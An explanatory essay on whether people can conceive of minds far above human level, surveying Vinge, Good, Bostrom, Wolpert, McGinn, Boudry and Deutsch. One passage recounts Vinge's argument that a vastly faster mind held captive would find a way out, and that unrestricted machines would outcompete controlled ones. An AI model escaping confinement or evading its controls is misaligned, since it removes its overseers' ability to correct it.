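# Can we conceive of intelligence far above human level, and does the difficulty matter for planning?

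## What the question asks

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually every field that matters. Mathematicians, philosophers and novelists have written about such minds since at least the 1960s. They disagree about whether people can form a useful idea of one, and about whether long-term plans should change if people can't.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this difficulty when writing fiction. The hero of his early story "Bookworm, Run!" is a chimpanzee whom a computer has raised to human intelligence, as Olson notes in *Singularity*, a survey of Vinge's fiction. Vinge never wrote the sequel he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean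 uncertainty*, an encyclopaedia entry on reasoning about smarter agents, reprints the passage in which Vinge quotes Campbell's letter.

Campbell's objection is about what a story needs. Vinge could write the chimpanzee because he was at least as clever as it was. To write the amplified human, he would have had to come up with that person's plans and insights, which would have required the same intelligence. Someone drafting a law or dividing a research budget may not need to know such a mind's thoughts at all. So it helps to ask what kind of conceiving a task requires before asking whether anyone can do it.

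### Four things "conceive" can mean

The most demanding sense of "conceive" is to think the greater mind's thoughts, which means having its ideas and reaching its decisions by the same reasoning. Vinge needed to do this and could not.

A person can also describe a mind by function, saying what it can do without saying what its thoughts are or how it works. One example is "It proves theorems that no mathematician can prove." Such a description may be precise and even testable.

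Predicting a mind's results means predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it, for example that the patient will recover or that the other side will lose the case. This usually requires some idea of the mind's goals, which a list of its abilities does not provide.

The question can also ask whether people could understand a greater mind's results once they were explained. In *Vernor Vinge*, an interview in Lightspeed magazine, Vinge describes two extremes. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the present, someone could explain the modern world to him and he would understand it in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Much of the dispute is over whether people faced with a superintelligence would be more like Twain or the goldfish.

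A novice who knows the rules of chess watches a grandmaster play an ordinary club member. She cannot think the grandmaster's thoughts. If she could predict each of his moves, she could play them herself and be just as strong, a point Arbital makes about the chess computer Deep Blue. But she can describe him by function, as someone who finds winning moves that other players miss, and she can predict the result before the first move. When he shows her afterwards why he gave up a knight (the pawn has to capture, which opens a line, and the rook then gives mate), she can follow each step and check it on the board. Other moves are harder to explain to her. He may say that a quiet bishop retreat just felt right, or give a reason that takes years of play to appreciate.

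The abilities also don't come in a fixed order. If the grandmaster plays another grandmaster, the novice can no longer predict who will win, but she may follow the explanations as easily as before.

Chess is an easy case for the onlooker because the rules are fixed, everyone knows that both players want to win, and the novice has the same sort of brain as the grandmaster and might reach that level with enough practice. The example shows that a person can have one of these abilities without another, but not which of them people would keep when facing a mind much further ahead of them, in a world without fixed rules.

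*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several senses in which large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, might be "alien". A system may outdo people at tasks they recognise. It may produce ideas that people were unlikely to have but can follow once they see them. Or it may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists, so that an explainer would lack the terms to explain them. The paper treats it as an open empirical question whether trained models contain any such distinctions. It adds that researchers might find one inside a model, switch it on and off and measure its effect on the model's behaviour without being able to state what it is about. They could then describe the distinction well by its function, even though nobody could think it.

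The word "we" is also ambiguous. Vinge recalls in the Lightspeed interview that a friend in robotics accepted his claims about the future, except the claim that it would be unintelligible. The friend said it would be intelligible to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence". People with amplified minds might well conceive of what their ancestors could not. But people as they are now have to do the planning, so "we" here means them.

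### How much better, and better than whom

The oldest of the standard definitions comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. This led Good to the idea of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI that improves AI brings very rapid gains in capability, and to his remark that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make. His definition gave him no way to predict how later machines would work. Ultraintelligent machines would design them, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

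The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought "superintelligence" into general use, and his definition changed slightly over the years. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in nearly all fields, and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them. He left open whether it would run on a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay called *Superintelligence*, described a general intelligence far ahead of the most able people "in every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, gives the definition most people now cite: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (2025), an essay on using AI to extend human thinking,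 quotes this definition and notes that Bostrom also allows for domain-specific superintelligence, which far surpasses people in one field and is useless outside it. A chess program fits that description, but the dispute is about the general kind.

These definitions differ in what they measure the machine against. Good compares it with any individual person. Bostrom (1998) compares it with the best individual brains. He excludes companies and the scientific community because, he argues, they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain, such as holding a real-time conversation. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) informally characterise superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. This bar is higher than the earlier two, so a machine could easily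 meet Good's definition and still fall short of it.

The comparison with organisations is also useful because they are the nearest familiar thing to a mind that no single person can fully understand. Bostrom mentions that a new computer chip took about 400 engineers when he was writing. Presumably none of them understood the whole design, though any of them could say what the chip did.

All of these descriptions set a level of performance without specifying what goes on inside the system. Genewein and colleagues place superintelligence on a continuum with a formal endpoint, which they call Universal AI and regard as well understood in theory. A theory of the endpoint still leaves open many questions about the machines people might build on the way there.

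### Faster, more numerous, or better in kind

A mind can surpass a human one in different ways, some harder to picture than others. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that is better in kind. He found it hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence, according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system "across many very general domains", so today's companies and universities do not qualify. A quality superintelligence, according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, is at least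 as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, compares the three forms to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. The speed form is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity, and the quality form is close to his strong superhumanity. The collective form does not fit neatly into either category, although Vinge thought that networks of computers and their users might "wake up" as a superhuman entity, and he expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves.

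In the speed form, a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one gets through a year of thought in about 32 seconds, because a year contains about 31.56 million seconds. If a person talking to it pauses for one second, it has eleven and a half days to think. An eight-hour working day gives it some 900 years. Vinge used the same factor to argue against keeping such a mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner at home by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given a few years, he argued, they would surely find a way out. Three years of planning would take about a minute and a half of the captors' time.

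The figure of a million for machine speed-up comes mostly from hardware. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, and the notes in *Superintelligence 5* give ten million for the speed of components and two million for communication between them. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an online essay, reaches a million by supposing that brain-like circuits would need about a thousand clock cycles for a thought and run through billions of cycles a second. These figures are for parts, and applying them to a whole mind assumes that nothing else in the machine slows its thinking. The speed-up also applies only to thought. A cell culture that needs a month to grow still needs a month, which a mind running a million times faster would experience as about 82,000 years. A bottleneck is an input like this, something other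 than thinking that limits how fast a task can go.

A fast human-like mind would have no single thought that a person could not also have, but it would have more thoughts than people could keep up with. Vinge's worry about the strong kind is different. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life, and he evidently expected that it would not. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. Vinge complained that many speculations about superintelligence rely only on the fast-human model. Bostrom similarly wrote that advantages in a machine's architecture and learning methods are harder to predict than advantages in speed and memory, and may matter more.

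*Superintelligence 5* summarizes Bostrom as arguing that each form of superintelligence is best suited to different tasks, but that any of them could eventually bring about the others. If so, the easy case could lead to the hard one, because a mind whose thoughts people can picture might build one whose thoughts they can't.

### Three claims in dispute

People who ask about planning tend to think intelligence far above human level could arrive within a working lifetime. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom made a case for its arrival in the first third of this century. Genewein and colleagues observe that many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), once far-fetched speculation, within the next decade. They do not rule out that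 progress will keep accelerating after AGI is reached.

People disagree about whether we can model a superintelligence. Some say that we cannot picture such a mind, others that we could understand anything it understands, and others that we can predict what it would achieve but not how. Planners can prepare if they can foresee what a superintelligence would do, or even just the results. Otherwise, they need to base their plans on something other than a forecast. Doubts about modelling do not always lead people to give up on planning. Vinge held that human beings have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", though he admitted that it might be hard to tell how best to use that freedom. Bostrom thought that humanity's future might one day depend on such conditions, in particular on the goals that designers build into the first systems.

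Another claim is that people can conceive of replacing human intelligence with something better. This seems to require only a thin idea of the replacement, perhaps just a mind like ours with more of what we prize in it. "Better" can mean more capable or more worth having. If people can conceive of a successor more worth having, planners need to justify keeping human beings at the centre of a long-term plan. If they cannot, "something better" is too indefinite to be a planner's goal. Vinge was drawn to both answers. The most he could ask for was that humans should become their own successors, yet he thought the era that followed would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil".

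The remaining claim is that later intelligence will overcome the practical barriers that stop us now, such as ageing or the distance between stars. This matters for planning because it could justify deferral, which means leaving a problem for a later and more capable intelligence to solve. Decades of effort on a hard problem today might achieve very little if the claim is right, but those who waited will have lost decades of work if it is wrong. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop "all sorts of theoretically possible technologies" quickly. Genewein and colleagues caution that even progress far beyond human level would not make a machine omnipotent, or guarantee that it could cure ageing or restore the planet's climate.

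Accepting one of these claims limits which others a person can consistently hold. For example, someone who counts on a later intelligence to cure ageing is predicting one of its results. They can consistently do this while believing that people cannot think such a mind's thoughts, but they have no grounds for the prediction if they believe that people can know nothing at all about greater minds.

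## The view that minds far above ours cannot be pictured

Vinge is the best-known defender of the view that people can know little or nothing about minds far above their own, though he put it more strongly at some times than others. He called the arrival of superhuman intelligence the Singularity, and said in the Wired interview *Singular Visionary* that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He told another interviewer, Jayme Lynn Blaschke, that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". His 1993 essay gives his reasons.

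### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge thought writers of "hard" science fiction were the first to feel the problem, because they try to work out in detail what technology may do for people. They had once set their wilder fantasies millions of years ahead, but more and more of them now felt "an opaque wall across the future" in the near term. Even a story about an empire of a few planets seemed to need characters who were more than human.

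Vinge's explanation starts from who does the inventing. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. Vinge expected greater minds to open up another gap of that size, partly because they would create still greater minds. Forecasters extrapolate from things like the past pace of human invention or what people have wanted from it. A forecaster in 1900 who was wrong about aeroplanes at least knew that people would build them, and why. Vinge argued that once something other than people drives events, "our old models must be discarded".

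Speed alone would not make the future impossible to picture. If developments that people expected in a million years arrive within a century, as Vinge thought likely, a forecaster has the dates wrong but may still be able to describe what is coming. Vinge's claim depends on minds that are better in kind, and to support it he used the example of a dog's mind that is sped up and lives a thousand years without gaining a human insight.

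It is hard to dispute that extra time alone would not give a dog human abilities. But the example compares two kinds of mind we already know, and we view them from the more capable side. It shows that extra time fails to close at least one gap in ability, but it leaves open whether there is another such gap above us. Dogs also lack language and writing, so they can't record what they learn for later dogs. People can, and they have achieved a good deal over a thousand years with much the same brains.

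A creature can know something about another that is far more intelligent. A dog knows that the person picking up the lead is about to go out. Hal Finney (1998) made this point in an online debate about Vinge's ideas, writing that we may be like ants to such intelligences, but ants can successfully predict some aspects of human behaviour.

Vinge himself made many predictions about the world after superhuman intelligence arrives. He thought a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a society of smaller minds, some very competent, communicating at rates far beyond speech or writing. He thought that in the best case people could live as long as the universe does. He also argued that rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. This last prediction is mainly about human builders, so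 it is the only one that doesn't require knowing what that world would be like.

In a September 1998 reply that the economist Robin Hanson forwarded to a mailing list, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". If this weaker claim is what he meant, the conflict disappears. He said he liked to speculate about what would follow, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so, and he ranked the possibilities. The first was a very abrupt takeoff, spread across many small connected systems, and the second was no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software.

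Vinge's remark about initial conditions also depends on the weaker claim. He wrote that people could make things happen in ways "less inimical than others", and he compared this to starting an avalanche. Someone standing on a slope above a village can't predict where a particular block of snow will stop, but they know the snow will go downhill, which is reason enough to stay off the slope. If we could know nothing at all about the far side of the Singularity, we would have no reason to prefer one starting point to another. So his advice is consistent with a future that is harder to understand than any before it, but not with one that is "intrinsically unknowable".

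In a 2008 interview with Orban, which appears in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said he was still closer than most people to the view that nobody can see past the singularity, and he repeated his goldfish comparison. But he also said that what humanity does clearly matters to the outcome, especially if the transition takes years.

### Wolpert on what evolution left out

Vinge's case rests on comparisons with animals. David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, tries to turn such comparisons into arguments in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). His main subject is whether parts of reality lie beyond anything humans could conceive. He works through twelve numbered questions and discusses greater minds mostly at the end.

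Wolpert distinguishes being unable to conceive of something from ordinary ignorance. Nobody will ever know how many cells were in a particular dinosaur that lived 90 million years ago where his house now stands, but everybody understands the question. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't even conceive of a question. Wolpert asks whether there are ideas as basic as "question" and "answer" that we need for understanding the physical world but can't form. The distinction also matters for planning. Not knowing what year a superintelligence will arrive is ordinary ignorance, which planners deal with all the time.

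Wolpert begins his argument from evolution by noting that abstract intelligence has been exceedingly rare throughout the history of life. Other complicated abilities, such as sight, defence against microbes and picking out one voice from many, have been common across species. He thinks the simplest explanation is that the drawbacks of high intelligence usually outweigh its benefits to an organism. Gram for gram, the brain uses far more energy than almost any other organ, and it uses a lot even at rest. He also cites research suggesting that the brain's structure and the way it processes information both save energy.

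From this he infers that natural selection gave humans roughly the least ability that a social omnivore needed in the African forest and savanna. If a complete science requires an ability that neither helped our ancestors survive nor came as a side effect of one that did, we should expect to lack it. As a sign of how little ability selection provided, he mentions that people can hold only about seven items in working memory.

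The weak point is the clause about side effects. Nobody on the savanna needed quantum mechanics either, so an argument based only on the resources brains need would predict that humans can't do it. Wolpert opens by asking why the achievements of Einstein and Gödel so far exceed what survival required. He suggests that people used their hands and early knowledge to build tools for thinking, which led to more knowledge and then to better tools. But he doubts that this process ever produced a wholly new kind of ability, and thinks it may only have enlarged the few our ancestors started with. That could be right, but it means that the resources brains need no longer settle the question by themselves. We would also need to know which abilities arise as side effects or grow out of tools, and no list of them exists.

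*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) describes naturalists who draw the opposite conclusion from the brain's energy use. They argue that evolution would not have given us such a demanding organ unless it made the world intelligible. This argument isn't decisive either, because it gives us reason to trust our understanding of the parts of the world that affected our ancestors' survival, but little reason to trust it elsewhere.

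### What other species can tell us

Wolpert's next argument is statistical. Every other species that has ever lived lacks some of the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully, since human science contains things that none of its members could grasp. The only open case is our own species. Wolpert suggests treating the others as data and applying something like Laplace's law of succession, a rule for predicting the next case from a run of earlier ones. He calls the argument crude but concludes that humans very probably lack some of these abilities too.

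He doesn't write out the rule, but it is short. Suppose that some feature turns up at an unknown rate p, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely to begin with. The chance that the first n cases all have the feature is the average of pⁿ over those values, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance that the first n + 1 cases all have it is 1/(n + 2). So after n cases that all had the feature, the chance that the next one has it is

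1/(n + 2) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

After three cases, this gives a 4/5 chance that the next species also lacks something. Wolpert speaks of billions of species. After one billion cases, the chance rises to about 0.999999999, which leaves roughly a one in a billion chance that humans lack nothing.

The same rule would have misjudged humans some 40,000 years ago. If an observer had asked of each species whether it could do calculus, the answer would have been no a billion times in a row. The observer would then have given the next species one chance in a billion, and would have said no for any particular species, including ours. Yet Boudry and colleagues point out that human biology has not changed significantly since then, so humans already had the brain they would later use to do calculus.

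A defender of the rule could answer that it was right about nearly every species and wrong about only one. The rule also allowed for an eventual success. The chance that the next m species all fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one half when m equals n. So the observer should have given about even odds that at least one of the next billion species would manage calculus. But this defence doesn't help Wolpert, because he is asking about the one species for which the rule failed, not a species drawn at random.

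Humans may not belong in the same group, or what statisticians call the reference class, as the other species in Wolpert's data. He counts those species as deficient because they can't follow human science. Humans can, so they are already the exception on the only test he gave the others. He wants to know whether humans would fail a harder test, which no species has taken.

The count of species is also misleading. Closely related species are not independent trials, and beetle species presumably all lack algebra for much the same reason. If only twenty separate lineages count, the rule gives 21/22, or about 95%, and with five it gives 6/7, or about 86%. Someone could also restrict the class to species that store knowledge outside their heads and build on it over generations. Wolpert dismisses the cultural evolution of other primates and of whales as inconsequential for his purposes, so on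 that definition n is zero. The rule then gives one half, which is just its starting assumption.

Putting humans in a class of one is a little too convenient. Every species is unique in something, and by the same reasoning we could exempt hummingbirds from all comparisons because they hover. Writing and mathematics are at least obviously connected to doing science. But nobody knows whether they are enough for a complete science, so the figure of one in a billion should carry no weight.

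Wolpert's conclusion may well still be true. It is modest, because a species counts as deficient if it lacks even one ability that full understanding requires. It would be surprising if a brain that evolved for other purposes had all of them, and this reasoning does not depend on counting other species.

### Whether language and mathematics confine us

Wolpert's more original argument concerns the form of human knowledge. He observes that all mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols drawn from a finite set. "1 + 1 = 2", for example, is a string of five symbols. A proof is a finite sequence of such strings, and physics is written in mathematics. Human conversation has the same structure. Either reality happens to fit the form in which people talk, or people have described only the part of reality that fits it. Wolpert imagines an ant that can formulate the rules of the universe only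 as pheromone trails, and asks whether it would think itself lucky to have exactly the ability it needed.

Wolpert is equally suspicious of the success of mathematics. Category theory shows that nearly all other branches of mathematics are variations on one very simple structure. Mathematicians tend to find this simplicity beautiful, but Wolpert suggests that it may reflect the limits of their minds, and that more complex mathematics may be out of reach.

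One might object that people can already describe mathematics that exceeds the limit, such as logics with infinitely long sentences. Wolpert answers that they do so in finite papers, and so can only "point at" the infinite structures without holding them in mind. That seems right, and may be enough for his purpose. But a planner needs something close to this kind of pointing. Someone who can't think a greater mind's thoughts may still be able to describe what it does, which also points at something they can't fully grasp.

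It is hard to say what would count as evidence for facts that no row of symbols could express. People would presumably fail to notice them as facts, so our lack of examples is not evidence for or against Wolpert's view. He suggests that such facts might show up in things people treat as random, such as the outcome of a quantum measurement, or as arbitrary, such as the values of the physical constants. A mind with more ability might find that these have an explanation.

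Wolpert points out that his own essay is also a finite row of symbols, so by its own argument it may be incomplete, and something inexpressible may even prove it wrong. He compares this with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no sufficiently powerful and consistent system of mathematics can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians carry on anyway, because the bare possibility of a contradiction is no reason to expect one. This is a fair defence, but it applies equally to trust in human science, since the bare possibility that something inexpressible would overturn our physics is no reason to expect that it will.

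### How Wolpert proposes to find out

Wolpert doesn't want to leave the question to philosophers, and he ends by listing six ways people might answer it. They might build a computer that can do what no ordinary computer could do in any amount of time, or extend their own minds through better external tools or implants. They might learn to communicate with whales, or with networks of trees, which he calls very speculative. They might contact extraterrestrials and put the question to them. They might also design biological descendants with greater minds, or build artificial ones. He expects successors of these last two kinds within 50 to 100 years and proposes that we ask them.

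No laboratory could run any of these experiments next year, except possibly talking to whales. Asking a successor has a further difficulty. If it answered that there is a great deal we can't conceive of, the people who asked would have to take its word for it, unless the answer came with something they could check. For example, if the successor could reliably predict when a single radioactive atom would decay, physicists would have strong evidence that it understood something they had missed, even if they never learned what. The proposal also assumes that the successor would understand the question and answer it honestly in human language, which is a lot to assume about a mind that is supposed to be beyond us.

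In the discussion of artificial successors, Wolpert defends a version of Vinge's wall. He expects AI systems to make agreements with one another through smart contracts, programs that carry out a bargain automatically. These contracts can contain any program, and no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. So he concludes that networks of these systems will soon behave in ways that people can't predict "even in theory". He sees a foretaste of this in the flash crash of 2010, when simple trading programs took about 1,000 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes.

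The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The result shows that no single method works for every program, though people can still prove what a particular contract will do. It also applies to any machine that computes in the ordinary way, however intelligent. If the market is unpredictable for this reason, it is unpredictable for the superintelligence too, and the difficulty has nothing to do with how far its mind is above ours.

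### Cognitive closure and the reply from tools

Philosophers had argued about limits of this sort long before Wolpert. Colin McGinn coined the term "cognitive closure" for a mind's inability ever to grasp some property or theory because of the way it forms concepts. A dog, for example, is closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn thinks humans are closed to the solutions of several old philosophical problems, above all how a brain gives rise to consciousness. He thinks the solution to that problem isn't supernatural and that a different kind of mind might find it easy. In his view, humans understand things by breaking them into elements and finding the laws that connect them, and consciousness can't be understood that way.

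Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accept the definition and spell out how strict it is. The obstacle must lie in the mind, so our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because any creature in our position would share it. The obstacle must also hold in principle, not only for lack of time or money. Finally, it must be complete, so that no true theory of the thing is available at all.

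Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn's evidence doesn't meet this standard. He describes how the head spins when one tries to see how grey matter could produce experience. This is a failure to grasp something intuitively, and they argue that people can have an intuitive grasp or a true theory without the other. People found the view that the sun goes round the earth easy to grasp, and it was false. In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a combination of two places at once, and perhaps nobody will ever find that natural, but physicists still use the equations to make extremely accurate predictions. If people can have the right theory of the quantum world without an intuitive grasp of it, then bewilderment about consciousness is poor evidence that the right theory is out of reach.

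The later paper by Boudry and colleagues extends this to a more general case for tools. Mathematicians can work out how many edges and faces a tesseract (the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube) has, though probably none of them can visualize one as they can a cube. Climate scientists use tools to model the atmosphere because none of them could do it with an unaided brain. Physicists collectively understand every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but probably no single physicist does. So the limits of one unaided brain, they argue, are a poor guide to the limits of many brains with instruments, computers and mathematics. Intuition can also catch up to some extent. Experts in quantum mechanics often sense that a result is wrong before doing the calculation.

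They also imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited the earth around 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reported that these creatures evolved among medium-sized objects at low speeds, and would therefore never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, although their facts about human evolution were right. What they left out was writing, mathematics and cooperation. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which have fixed limits, while people with their tools are more like a general-purpose computer, which can run any program if it has enough time and memory. (The physicist David Deutsch defends a stronger version of this, on which no explanation at all is closed to us.)

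If the comparison with computers holds, it undermines both Vinge's dog and Wolpert's species count, because both take their evidence from minds that the comparison likens to adding machines. The comparison is offered only as a possibility, though, and Wolpert has an answer. He agrees that tools have extended our reach enormously, but he could say that people still write down curved space-time and the quantum state in finite rows of symbols, so these ideas show how far the old abilities stretch. Settling this would require a way to tell a new kind of ability from a very large extension of an old one, and neither side has proposed one.

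Boudry and colleagues hold that anyone who declares a problem closed to us must show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring us any closer to a solution. McGinn declares consciousness closed to us without showing this. To know that it is closed, he would have to know a good deal about consciousness, the human mind and why the two don't fit, which is more than his theory allows him to know. The same demand applies to anyone who declares that a superintelligence is "intrinsically unknowable". It applies less to Wolpert, who mostly asks whether such limits exist and gives reasons to suspect that they do.

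Proponents of the tools reply acknowledge a limitation. They doubt that science will ever run into a wall, but they think it might get stuck in a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last. That is reassuring about what humans could understand in principle, but less so for planning. A much faster mind would have moved on long before people had worked out one of its theories, so the explanation could come too late even if they were capable of understanding all of it.

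### From some things to everything

We can safely conclude that some things escape human understanding. Much of what science already contains is beyond an unaided brain, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if brains and tools together could reach everything else. Even Boudry and colleagues, the optimists in this debate, say it would be hubris to assume that people will one day represent all of reality and comprehend every theory.

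The ideas we lack would prevent us from saying anything useful about a superintelligence only if they mattered for every question we want to ask about it, and neither Vinge nor Wolpert argues that they do. Their examples bear most directly on whether people could think the greater mind's thoughts, and to some extent on whether they could follow its explanations. The examples hardly bear on whether people could describe such a mind by its functions, or predict what it will achieve as opposed to how. A dog has no idea what a mortgage is, but it can correctly expect that the house will be warm tonight and that the family will leave at eight and come back at six.

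The dog's knowledge is real but not secure. It has learned a pattern without learning what keeps the pattern going, so it has no warning when that changes. When the family sells the house, the dog's predictions all fail at once, for a reason it could never have considered.

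## The view that nothing a greater mind understands is closed to us

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who pioneered quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. A dog could never work out why its family sold the house, however long it lived with them. Deutsch thinks people will never be in the dog's position, whatever minds they share the world with.

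Part of the book replies to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested in the New Statesman that some aspects of reality may elude us "just as surely as Einstein's ideas would baffle a chimpanzee". Deutsch rejects the comparison. *Book Review*, an online summary of his book, quotes his prediction that artificial scientists and philosophers will never "wield concepts or arguments that humans are inherently incapable of understanding".

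His argument, pieced together from the book and from later essays and interviews, goes like this:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. The human brain is a universal computer, so it can carry out any computation that another mind can, given enough time and memory.
3. Tools can make up any difference in speed and memory.
4. Explaining is also a universal ability, so a being that can create explanations at all can in principle reach every explanation.
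5. Therefore no mind is better than ours in kind.

If this view is right, nothing could be strongly superhuman in Vinge's sense. A superintelligence could only be a faster or larger version of the kind of mind we already have.

### What makes a computer universal

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a long paper tape divided into squares. It looks at one square at a time and follows a fixed table of rules that specify what to write there and where to move next. To add one to a binary number, for example, it starts at the right-hand end. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves one square to the left. If it finds a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011, which is eleven, it changes the last two digits to 0 and the digit before them to 1, leaving 1100, which is twelve.

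That machine can only add one. Turing showed how to write a table of rules for a machine that can imitate any other. The operator copies the other machine's table onto the tape in code, followed by the number to work on. The universal machine then repeatedly looks up what the other machine would do next and does it. To switch to a new task, the operator changes only the tape, much as we install a program on a laptop.

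Surprisingly simple systems can be universal. O'Reilly's *Universality Is Everywhere*, a chapter of a programming textbook, describes several. There also seems to be no level of computation above universality. Wolfram Science, a site on the theory of simple programs, explains that a universal system can emulate even systems built in a more complicated way than it is, so those systems can't do a more sophisticated kind of computation.

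Deutsch adds a claim about physics. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he writes that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory could emulate anything that physical objects do, in as much detail as we like. A brain is a physical object, so some program could emulate it. It is easier to see that a brain can imitate a computer, since anyone who can follow the rules for adding one can carry out the computer's steps with a pencil and enough paper.

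All of this concerns which answers a machine can eventually reach, not how long it takes or whether anyone involved understands them.

### Following the steps and seeing the point

A six-year-old can learn three rules for ones and zeros in an afternoon. AND gives 1 if both inputs are 1, OR gives 1 if at least one of them is, and NOT swaps 1 and 0. These rules, plus somewhere to store the results, are enough to do every calculation a computer does. With enough paper and patience, the child could therefore work through a calculation in quantum chemistry and get the right answer without knowing that it had anything to do with chemistry. If she lost a page, she couldn't work out what had been on it, and she might not notice that it was gone.

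So the ability to carry out any computation doesn't by itself give anyone the ability to understand it. Deutsch can accept this because he claims something different. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he considers a mind that has special hardware for some kind of insight. That hardware would have to work by exchanging signals with the rest of the mind. Engineers could therefore give the insight to a person who lacked it by building a device that sends the same signals and attaching it to them.

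This changes the claim from what people can understand to what they could become. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a short critique of Deutsch, objects that such radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence, and so wouldn't show that human intelligence is universal. Deutsch could reply that people with pencils are augmented too, and nobody thinks they are no longer human. There may be no sharp line between a pencil and a new brain part. But a device that nobody has designed won't help planners follow an explanation next year, so they have to work with the brains and tools they have.

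Another of Deutsch's answers to Patel causes more trouble for the argument. Asked in effect how much hardware matters, he said that even an ape could in principle have a fully human intellect if someone transferred the program from a human mind by making intricate changes to the ape's neurons. If he is right, apes already have good enough hardware, so universal computation can't be what allows us to understand quantum mechanics when they don't. The difference must be in the program. But a greater mind's program could also differ from ours, and then having brains that are universal computers wouldn't help us understand what it understands, just as it doesn't help apes understand quantum mechanics.

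alanf, a commenter on the forum LessWrong who defends Deutsch, argues that once we know how to write AGIs, speed and memory won't limit our understanding. Any limit would have to come from some other factor, and he asks what that could be. The ape suggests an answer, which is the program that the brain is running. Deutsch therefore needs his separate claim that human explaining is already universal.

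### Whether explaining is all or nothing

Deutsch supports that claim partly with an account of thinking he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. People guess at an explanation, criticise the guess and guess again. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that every thinking being, biological or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally this way, which would include a superintelligence.

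However, two minds can use the same method without being able to reach the same ideas. Criticism can only improve on guesses that someone has made, and Deutsch himself describes the space of ideas as far too large to search exhaustively. The parts a mind searches depend on the kinds of guesses that tend to occur to it. If evolution left the human program with no tendency to make certain kinds of guesses, people might guess and criticise forever without making them.

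In the book Deutsch also argues that a realm only superhumans could explain would be like the supernatural, and that anyone willing to accept one might as well have kept the Greek myths. But a theory could be beyond us without being like the supernatural. It could be ordinary science to the minds that hold it, just as our science is ordinary to us even though chimpanzees can't understand it. Deutsch would say that chimpanzees set no precedent, because they don't explain anything. That may be a good reason to reject Rees's analogy, but it doesn't show that our understanding has no limit.

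Patel asked Deutsch what could prove the view wrong. Deutsch answered that no experiment could, because the view is a philosophical theory, but that each particular claim of a limit turns out to be a bad explanation. Someone who merely asserts that a thing is impossible could as easily assert that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago and is reciting prepared remarks. A claim of a limit needs an argument, such as the mathematical proofs that some propositions are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle them. Even those limits may matter less than they seem to. Deutsch said that if a law of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists couldn't calculate the function's values, but they could still write it down and study its properties.

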